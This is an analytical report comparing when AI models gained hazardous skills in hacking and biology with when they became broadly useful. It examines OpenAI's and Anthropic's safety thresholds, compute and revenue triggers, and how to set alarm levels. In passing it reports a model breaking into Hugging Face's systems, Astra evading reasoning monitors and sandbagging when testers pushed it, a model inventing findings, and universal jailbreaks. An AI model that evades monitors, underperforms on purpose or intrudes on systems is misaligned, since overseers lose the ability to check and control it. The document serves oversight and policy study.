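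Employers can also retry, for example by ordering ten versions of a logo and keeping the best one, as long as choosing doesn't take much time. An attacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, whereas someone has to open and inspect each version of a 3D model. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge was too lenient to replace human inspection. The attacker's advantage therefore depends on how easily people can recognize success, which also affects which skills companies can train by reinforcement learning.

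The attacker's advantage is a reason to expect harm from unreliable models. It can't explain why the virology scores came early, because those scores are averages over single answers. But it may affect what people count as a milestone. Mythos Preview's first complete attack on The Last Ones drew attention although the model succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. If a first success is enough, AI had reached paid freelance work at least six months earlier, when Manus completed six projects.

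### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because people and organizations have to change how they work before they benefit. Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factories gained much from it only after their owners redesigned the buildings and reorganized the work.

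Slow adoption can explain why AI's effects on output and employment lag behind its abilities, but not why an agent fails a freelance project in a test, because that result doesn't depend on whether anyone has adopted the agent.

Weaknesses in the tests may also explain some of what looks like slow adoption. Hong and colleagues note that AI keeps mastering new benchmarks while its economic impact grows more slowly. They add that benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade and set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, and that companies sometimes train models for the test. A firm that hesitates to buy a high-scoring model may have correctly judged that the model isn't useful enough yet.

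### Where evaluators look

Evaluators started testing for hazards before they started measuring paid work. AISI has tested models since 2023, while the Remote Labor Index and GDPval both appeared in autumn 2025. Hazard testers also try hard to elicit a model's full abilities, for example by turning off its safeguards.

The tests of paid work began late, but that probably didn't distort the dates much. The best models of autumn 2025 still scored below the halfway mark on both tests, and earlier models would presumably have done worse. The choice of what to measure matters more. Each hazard test covers one narrow field, while the tests of paid work cover many, and some narrow skill will nearly always be ahead of a broad average.

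Hazardous skills can appear to come first simply because the earliest of several is compared with broad usefulness. Suppose models reach expert level in different skills at times scattered evenly over four years, regardless of how dangerous the skills are. Half of all skills would reach that level within 24 months, while the first of any three would reach it after 12 months on average. If broad usefulness arrives when half of all skills reach expert level, the earliest of three hazardous skills would precede it by a year on average, as would the earliest of three harmless ones.

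Averaging the three leads removes this bias. The average lead over GDPval is about 10 months, which could easily be chance under these assumptions. The average lead over the freelance projects is more than 21 months, which chance would almost never produce. But those projects involve a lot of drawing, video and 3D modeling, which are among the models' weakest areas, so the lead may have more to do with the models' difficulty with visual and audio work than with whether a skill is dangerous.

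The bar exam is a fairer comparison because it is also a written test of a single field. In that comparison, the harmless skill came first.

### Hazards as by-products of useful skills

One of the strongest objections to the claim is that a hazardous skill can't come before the useful skill that produces it. Anthropic, for example, attributed Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits to general improvements, including better coding. Demand for coding agents had risen sharply around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, about five months before Mythos Preview.

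Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the context to distinguish misuse from legitimate use. A persuasive email, for example, can be part of a marketing campaign or a fraud. On this view, most hazardous capabilities are ordinary capabilities used to do harm.

The objection does not refute the claim about broad usefulness, because programming is only a small part of paid work. It even suggests why dangerous capabilities could come before broad usefulness. Companies first train models for a few lucrative technical skills, some of which have dangerous uses, and most other work comes later.

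If this is right, hazardous skills should appear soon after the useful skills they depend on. Coding and hacking fit that pattern, but they are only one pair of skills. Biology is harder to judge because the virologists SecureBio asked in 2025 expected large benefits from such models but weren't yet using them.

### No common scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to any claim about how far AI has advanced. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a math test isn't 50% better at math than someone who gets 4. Likewise, an extra point on an AI benchmark may reflect a tiny improvement in ability or a huge one. Time horizons have the same problem. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, Lewis notes, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

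This rules out statements such as "AI is twice as far along in hacking as in office work". It is less of a problem for most of the dates, because they depend only on how models and people compared on the same test, and Lewis accepts that the order of scores is usually right. The exception is the hacking milestone, which has no human scores behind it. The gaps between dates are also measured in months, which, unlike benchmark points, are all about the same size.

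The objection still applies to the choice of milestones. Beating the median virologist may be easier or harder than satisfying clients on half of the freelance projects. If a second competent freelancer would satisfy the judges on 90% of the projects, the halfway mark is well below human level, and the hazardous skills' lead is longer than the table suggests. If the second freelancer would satisfy them on only 40%, Fable 5.2 has already reached human level on this work.

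Lewis also points out that designers set the difficulty of benchmarks to tell current models apart. When models pass a test therefore depends partly on when someone wrote it. This is a reason to trust the large gaps in the table more than the small ones, and hacking's four-month lag behind GDPval is too short to be strong evidence.

### Whether attackers adopt AI slowly too

If organizations take years to learn how to use a new technology, criminals and spies may too. This extends Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which mostly concerns legitimate users. They also expect defenders to benefit, and give the example of Google adding language models to the fuzzing tools it uses to look for flaws in open-source software. A model could then be capable of serious harm for years before much harm occurred.

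Criminals whose existing methods still work have little reason to change them, and the record so far gives this some support. There have been few serious cases of criminals using AI, and in the largest one the thieves may have needed it only because the victim was using it.

But serious harm may require only one capable group to adopt AI, whereas broad economic effects require millions of people to change how they work. That group doesn't need a regulator's approval or a reliable product, and it can tolerate embarrassing mistakes. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported took place while the typical firm was still working out what to use AI for, and it went ahead even though the model sometimes invented its findings.

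The delay is therefore likely to be shorter for attackers than for the economy as a whole, at least in hacking, where a model can do most of the work itself. The delay may be longer in biology, because an attacker would still need a laboratory and people who know how to use it.

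## How warning thresholds worked when models reached them

A developer has to decide how to release a new model before it knows whether attackers will adopt the model in weeks or in years. Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have published safety frameworks that settle part of this decision in advance. Between May 2025 and September 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached several of the companies' warning thresholds, or came close enough that the companies acted as though they had.

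### A capability, a test and a response

A safety framework names a capability, describes how to test for it, and commits the developer to a response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this for three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a field must offer a plausible and measurable route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be one that people couldn't have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI left out persuasion because it didn't meet these criteria.

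OpenAI starts with automated tests, and for each one it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. Closer study can follow, such as assessments by human experts or laboratory trials. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, so no single score determines the outcome. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which a board committee oversees.

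OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches its "High" threshold. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also needs safeguards during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

### High and Critical, CB-1 and CB-2

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical one "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". The framework gives a more specific definition for each field.

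| Field | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Develops working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal |

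Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". A model at CB-2 would be "functionally replacing rare expert talent". Anthropic considers such talent the limiting factor in developing new weapons.

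Both companies have a lower biology threshold that concerns beginners and known weapons, and a higher one that concerns experts and new weapons. Both companies' thresholds also depend on words such as "meaningful" that two careful people could apply differently to the same test results.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which requires stricter protections than any of its earlier models had needed. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them. According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's policy calls for stronger protections when a model reaches a threshold, or when the company hasn't yet determined that the model is far enough below it.

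The first warning had come about three months earlier, when Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't need the stricter standard but that one of its next models might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) confirms that work on the protections began before any model required them.

The new protections included classifiers, separate programs that read a conversation as it happens and block dangerous material. They covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and aimed to stop extended help with a whole project, not the release of single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the model. Because the model's files are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them, which gives the company a chance to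 notice the theft.

Anthropic said it might relax the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### OpenAI's first High ratings

OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching its High threshold for biology. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer, and rated it High. The randomized laboratory trial with novices was still running then, so OpenAI could not have known its result. In September 2026, OpenAI still called its similar conclusion about Astra precautionary.

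OpenAI warned about cybersecurity in December 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company had begun planning as if each new model could reach its High threshold. Its models' scores on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, and it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each release since.

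### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini and colleagues said they wanted defenders to start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. They were sure the danger was real because the model had already written working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked it for an exploit in the evening and found a complete one the next morning.

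There was little warning. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its best model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

Anthropic's decision to restrict the model also seems to have rested more on judgment than on a formal threshold. Its September 2026 system card lists chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misaligned behavior among the risks tested under its scaling policy, and reports hacking tests separately. A framework can therefore leave out the capability that turns out to matter most.

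The restriction on this class of model lasted nine weeks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model of the same class for general use in June. When a user asked Fable 5 about certain risky subjects, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, initially went only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. By November, organizations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the successor to Mythos 5, according to Anthropic.

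Nine weeks was a short head start, because few of the flaws Mythos Preview found in open-source software had been fixed even after five months. After June, defenders depended on Anthropic's safeguards to keep others from using the model's hacking skills.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI's strongest response followed a few days of test results. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its model Astra. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent.

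OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on August 18. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI later attributed the two-week pause to a separate incident in which another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so not all of this was a response to Astra's test results.

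OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 and confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. Two days later it released Astra, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. Its framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and it had already put new ones in place by the time it confirmed the rating. OpenAI's response seems consistent with the wording, but someone who read "halt further development" in 2025 would probably have expected more than a partial pause followed by a release within four weeks.

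The evidence for the rating was strong but incomplete. The definition refers to "many" well-protected systems, but OpenAI described successful attacks on only two, and Irregular concluded that Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. Results published three months later showed Astra carrying out complete attacks on AISI's Zero Energy network. Those attacks fit the second half of the definition better, although the network had no active defenders.

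The safeguards also improved but remained incomplete. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection could still catch some of the requests that the model didn't refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

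Critical is the highest level in the framework, so a much more dangerous successor would get the same rating as Astra. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it in mid-August. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any large reinforcement learning run.

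### Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the CB-2 threshold. Some of the evidence came from two exercises used as harmless stand-ins for weapons research, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth elements. Participants used the model to produce research reports, which graders scored.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. If 16 hours is two working days, the model made the work roughly seven times as fast by the graders' estimate. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and treated small variations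 on existing work as new ideas.

These results support Anthropic's decision, because CB-2 is about replacing rare experts, and much of what those experts contribute is judging which ideas are new and workable. The evidence that the model saves time is weaker because it relies on people's estimates, and such estimates proved unreliable in METR's 2025 trial with programmers.

Anthropic had said it held its similar judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold but doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

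### Acting before proof

In most of these cases, the company acted without proof that its model had crossed a threshold. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a developer must apply stronger safeguards if tests are inconclusive, because it has to show that the model is safe enough without them.

A simple calculation shows why this can be sensible. Let p be the chance that a model has crossed the threshold, H the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth adopting when

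p > C / H

Suppose the safeguards cost $200 million and would prevent $10 billion of expected harm if the model had crossed the threshold. They would be worth adopting if the chance that it had crossed were more than 2%. Waiting for proof would make sense only if safeguards cost nearly as much as the harm they prevent.

Because safeguards take time to build, OpenAI's framework also has the company start work on them when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before it makes a formal determination. Anthropic gave a similar reason for acting early with Opus 4, which let it test and refine its protections before it needed them.

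OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models during training and testing added about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work used. It also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

The safeguards of 2025 seem reasonable given what the companies knew. Some may have been unnecessary at the time, since the laboratory trial had a null result, but the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and most of its participants had less training than the people described in OpenAI's High threshold.

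The rule also depends on tests that can rule out a dangerous capability. Most written biology tests no longer can, because models outscore experts on them. Even a low score might be misleading if the model underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Astra could sandbag without being detected when testers pushed it to. To account for sandbagging, OpenAI's framework uses a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. There is no sign that Astra underperformed in its hacking tests, where its high scores caused concern.

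### Fields of danger instead of economic measures

Each of these decisions concerned a single field, and none depended on a measure of economic usefulness. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology three months before the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Astra was Critical in cybersecurity when it could complete only about a fifth of those projects. If a company had waited until a model could complete half of the projects, it would not yet have acted on any of these capabilities.

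OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement come closest to an economic measure because they measure productivity, though only inside the company's own laboratory. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model can reach Critical by producing one model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. For comparison, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, over a somewhat different period.

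The dates of the ratings are weak evidence that dangerous capabilities came first. The companies had chosen which fields to watch, and OpenAI's framework has no threshold for the share of paid work a model can do. A precautionary rating also records when a company stopped being confident that its model was below the threshold, which may be well before the model has the skill.

### How long the responses took

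The companies acted within about three months of their first warnings, and usually faster.

| Decision | First warning | Response | Time between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | February 2025 | May 2025 | About 3 months |
| High biology rating for ChatGPT agent | June 2025 | July 2025 | About a month |
| OpenAI's first High cyber rating | December 2025 | February 2026 | About 2 months |
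| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | About March 2026, in Anthropic's own tests | April 2026 | About a month |
| Critical cyber rating for Astra | August 6, 2026 | First controls by August 7, release with safeguards on September 3 | A day, then four weeks |

These times may make the companies look faster than they were, because a developer chooses when to announce a warning and can wait until its response is nearly ready. The companies look slower on biology if we measure from when a model gained the capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024 under its ordinary protections, later outscored 75% of virologists on SecureBio's test. If the test had existed at the time of release, that score would have been a reason to study the model more closely, though it doesn't prove that the model had crossed a threshold.

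An announced safeguard may also not be applied everywhere. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic's classifiers, one of the main protections it had adopted as a precaution, had been off for these chats over 11 months, an average of about 400,000 chats a day. This was less dangerous than the same failure in a public product would have been, because contractors are a smaller and more identifiable group than the public. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report and downgraded its own February verdict.

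### Developers judging their own models

Critics object that the companies write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean, while earning money from the models they approve. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic usually decides well, but describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". He wants Anthropic to say what score on the biology exercises would have triggered CB-2. Without such a number, each new model can score a little higher than the last and still pass.

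Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, only days after METR estimated that progress at the company was about twice as fast as before. Both findings could be correct, since AI can speed up researchers a lot without replacing them. But if progress can double in speed without triggering the threshold, the threshold may leave little time to prepare for what comes next.

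A company can also change its rules as its models approach them. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next level of protection, by the time it reached ASL-3. The company then released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4, though it said it had ruled out that the model needed ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. That explains why the company didn't consider itself bound by the promise, but outsiders still had no public standard for checking its claim that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4.

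Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists further changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Companies have good reasons to revise thresholds as they learn more, and a revision can make a threshold stricter. But revisions also make it harder to tell whether a model stayed below the original threshold.

Outside assessors could ease some of these concerns. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This gives outsiders a better view of the evidence, but under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership can still reject even its own Safety Advisory Group's advice.

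## Where to set warning thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic tied each of their thresholds to a single hazardous field and chose the levels themselves. The argument for setting such thresholds well below the point of danger is that hazardous skills can reach expert level before AI is broadly useful, and that safeguards take time to build. If both are true, a warning based on general ability or economic effects may come too late.

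### Testing the premises

The record supports the first premise, with one exception. Models outscored experts on virology questions and short AI research tasks more than a year before they matched professionals on GDPval's office tasks, but they reached expert-level hacking about four months after that. They would have crossed a warning threshold tied to GDPval in December 2025, four months before Claude Mythos Preview but seven months after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. GDPval is therefore a poor warning measure for both hazards, because it would have given some notice of expert-level hacking but none of the biological risk.

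A narrower economic measure might give better warning. Hacking skill seems to be a by-product of programming skill, so the surge in demand for coding agents in late 2025 was a reasonable sign that stronger hacking was coming. Sales to biologists would have given no such warning, because the virologists SecureBio asked weren't using the models that outscored them.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the safeguard. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, names three that could need long preparation: getting a model to refuse harmful requests reliably, protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from determined thieves, and making sure the model doesn't seek power for itself. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, write that most safety practices need over two years of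 preparation, but don't show how they arrived at that figure.

Refusals have gradually become harder to bypass. According to Computer Weekly, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to hours over several model generations, but every system they tested was still vulnerable.

The companies themselves responded much faster, within about three months of the first warning. But Anthropic had started building its protections before any model required them, so three months is closer to the time needed to finish and switch on a safeguard than the time needed to develop one. Building protection against a state's spies probably takes years.

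Even if both premises hold, some hazards don't need an early alarm. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud. If a model made fraud much easier, the first incidents would probably lead banks to improve their detection before losses became enormous. Waiting for the first incidents is reasonable when harm starts small and people can respond to it, but much riskier when the first incident could be a pandemic.

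### Karnofsky's tripwires

Karnofsky's paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes six "tripwires", which are capabilities that require a developer to have certain protections in place or delay the model. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Two of the tripwires concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if its advice can give a nonexpert a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. It crosses the second if it can raise several modest state weapons programs to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023.

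Two more tripwires concern hacking: the ability to raise a moderately resourced state to the level of the best intelligence services, and a dramatic acceleration in finding or exploiting valuable new software flaws. The last two are a dramatic increase in how much persuasion a dollar buys, and the automation or dramatic acceleration of AI research.

A capability made the list only if it could plausibly cause very large damage, for example, if it carried a real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion. It also had to require protections that are hard to put in place, since developers can adopt easy ones as soon as a risk looks plausible.

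By December 2026, models had most clearly crossed the tripwire for software flaws. Mythos Preview's results in April 2026 are best described as a dramatic acceleration. But Karnofsky had thought the case for enormous damage was weaker for the two hacking tripwires than for some of the others, partly because defenders can use the same skill. Since 2025, both companies have acted as though their models might have crossed the tripwire for basic biological weapons, without proof that they have. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was below the company's own threshold for new weapons, which resembles Karnofsky's second tripwire.

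A list like this would have directed attention to the right fields more than a year in advance. It would have been less useful for deciding when to act, because people can disagree about whether an acceleration is "dramatic".

### Uplift trials

Karnofsky addresses vague wording by pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice within about a year. For basic biological weapons, this would be a laboratory trial in which novices attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model. If a model does well on the limit eval, no remaining practical test could show that it is safe, so the developer should assume it may have crossed the tripwire.

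The 2025 randomized trial came close to this design, but it found no significant benefit, so it would not have triggered a warning. It also shows why a trial makes a poor first warning, because it was expensive and newer models came out before it ended.

Cheaper tests can fill the gap if they measure something a model would need in order to pass the limit eval. A low score then suggests that the model would probably fail the limit eval, but a high score doesn't show that it would pass. On this reasoning, the virology results of April 2025 were a good reason to start a trial and begin preparing safeguards, but not enough to establish that models were dangerous.

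Karnofsky also suggests a study that researchers could run before any model is good enough to worry about. Human experts would advise novices remotely, as a future model might. If the novices still failed, that would be evidence that expert advice alone isn't enough, and the threshold for advice could be higher. If they succeeded, developers would know roughly how good a model's advice has to be before it is dangerous.

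### Training compute

Laws on advanced AI have mostly relied on a simpler trigger, the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Its developer must then do more to assess and reduce risks. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

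The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers know before a model exists that it will cross the threshold, because they have to plan their computing power in advance. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains that developers must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they have met it. They can also argue that their model doesn't deserve the classification that meeting the threshold triggers.

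Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for the largest models up to mid-2025 can be used to check which models each law would have covered if it had applied from the start. The EU's threshold would have covered GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, in March 2023, 11 months before Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro, the earliest model known to have outscored the median virologist. Gemini 1.5 Pro was probably above the threshold too, at 1.6 × 10^25, but Epoch inferred that figure from benchmark scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

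California's threshold is ten times higher and would have covered far fewer models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outscored 75% of virologists, was trained with about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, roughly a third of the threshold. The first model clearly above the threshold was xAI's Grok-3, in early 2025. Epoch's best guess for Claude Opus 4 is also above it, though the plausible range runs from half to twice the threshold. Epoch could not give a figure for OpenAI's o3.

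The EU's lower limit covers dangerous models earlier, but it also covers many others. Epoch counted 33 models above it and could not rule out another 22. They include video generators and Aramco's Metabrain, which few people would put among the most dangerous AI systems. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's *Code of Practice* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) had assumed that its rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the limit within a few years.

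Compute also becomes a worse guide as developers learn to get more capability from each operation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* says the limit should change over time and capability benchmarks should supplement it. The European Commission can already classify a model by its capabilities. California's Department of Technology must assess the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

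Both laws use compute to determine which developers must test their models, and the test results to determine what happens next. California requires large developers to define and publish their own capability thresholds. Developers that sign the EU code must set risk tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. Using compute to decide who must test seems right, because it can be measured early and checked easily but doesn't distinguish a model with a virologist's expertise from one that generates video.

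### Revenue and profit

California's strictest duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This spares small companies the paperwork, and OpenAI and Anthropic are far above the limit. But revenue measures success with customers, and a company with little revenue can still release a dangerous model. The legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

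An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a much higher financial test. Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a report by The Information that a system would count as AGI only if it could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

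Willison (2026) reports in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that in October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft gave an independent panel of experts the job of verifying any claim to have reached AGI. In April 2026, Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments to it would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this wording that the AGI clause is dead.

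The profit test divided money between two companies, and nobody proposed it as a safety warning, but it still illustrates what happens when people define advanced AI by its economic results. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). In the same quarter, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking capabilities in Astra. Profit also depends on prices, competition and spending on data centers, none of which affects what a model can do for an attacker.

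The table shows when each trigger would first have sounded, if it had existed in time.

| Trigger | First alarm | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 training operations | March 2023 (GPT-4) | Doesn't identify the hazard |
| Outscoring the median virologist | February 2024 in hindsight, April 2025 in practice | May not reflect practical help |
| 10^26 training operations | Early 2025 (Grok-3) | Misses capable models trained with less |
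| Annual revenue of $500 million | 2025 or earlier | Misses small developers |
| Success in half of attempts at expert-level hacking tasks | April 2026 (Mythos Preview) | Leaves little time to prepare |
| Significant help for novices in a laboratory trial | Not yet | Slow and expensive |
| Completing half of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects | Not yet | Measures no hazard |
| $100 billion in profits | Not yet | Depends on the business more than the model |

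AI systems have not yet reached the warning thresholds based on broad economic success. Even the hacking test, which measured the right skill, had a threshold too high to give early warning, because a model that scores 50% on expert-level tasks is already too close to being dangerous.

### How far below the danger level

The right distance depends on how long the preparation takes and how fast the capability is growing. If the capability doubles at a steady rate, then

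alarm level = danger level / 2^(preparation time / doubling time)

Suppose that real danger begins when a model can reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert 12 hours, and that safeguards take six months to prepare. The 12-hour figure is only illustrative. It is the length of AISI's longest task, and nobody has shown that serious harm begins there. With AISI's older estimate that the time horizon doubles every 8 months, the warning threshold should be 12 / 2^(6/8), or about 7.1 hours. With its newer estimate of 4.7 months, the threshold should be about 5 hours.

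| Preparation time | Alarm level if the horizon doubles every 8 months | Alarm level if it doubles every 4.7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 7.1 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 12 months | 4.2 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 24 months | 1.5 hours | 21 minutes |

Overestimating the doubling time can leave a developer too little time to prepare. If it sets the alarm at 7.1 hours to get six months of warning, but the true doubling time is 4.7 months, it gets only 3.5 months. Underestimating the doubling time leads it to prepare too soon, which is usually less harmful.

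The preparation time matters even more. If Clymer and colleagues are right that it exceeds two years, the warning threshold should be a horizon of 21 minutes on the faster trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025, so at that pace the threshold would have been reached before the end of the year, when a 12-hour horizon would have seemed far off.

The formula assumes smooth growth, which did not hold in spring 2026. Extending the faster trend from Sonnet 4.5 gives a horizon of about 45 minutes by April. Instead, Mythos Preview did so well on the longest tasks that the AI Security Institute could no longer measure its horizon properly. A developer with an alarm at 5 hours might have seen a single model pass both the alarm and the danger level.

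A developer can allow for jumps by counting them as extra preparation time. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in hacking. Adding 7 months to the original 6 lowers the warning threshold from 5 hours to about 1.8. The interval between tests needs to be added too, because a developer that tests every three months may learn three months late that a model has crossed the threshold.

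No formula can determine the danger level. AISI's token limit makes its published horizons too short, which is another reason to set the warning threshold lower than the simple calculation suggests.

### A separate threshold for AI research

Faster AI research would reduce the warning time for every other hazard. If it halved the doubling time for hacking from 4.7 months to about 2.4, an alarm at 5 hours would give three months of warning instead of six. The threshold for AI R&D therefore has to come before the others, and well before AI can do all of a researcher's work.

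In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated R&D was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research. METR objected in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, that progress could accelerate enormously before full automation. For example, AI might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyze the results while people still chose the overall direction.

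METR also found the evidence against full automation weak. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even a unanimous result could not have distinguished a negligible risk from a 49% one. Five people initially gave other answers. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question.

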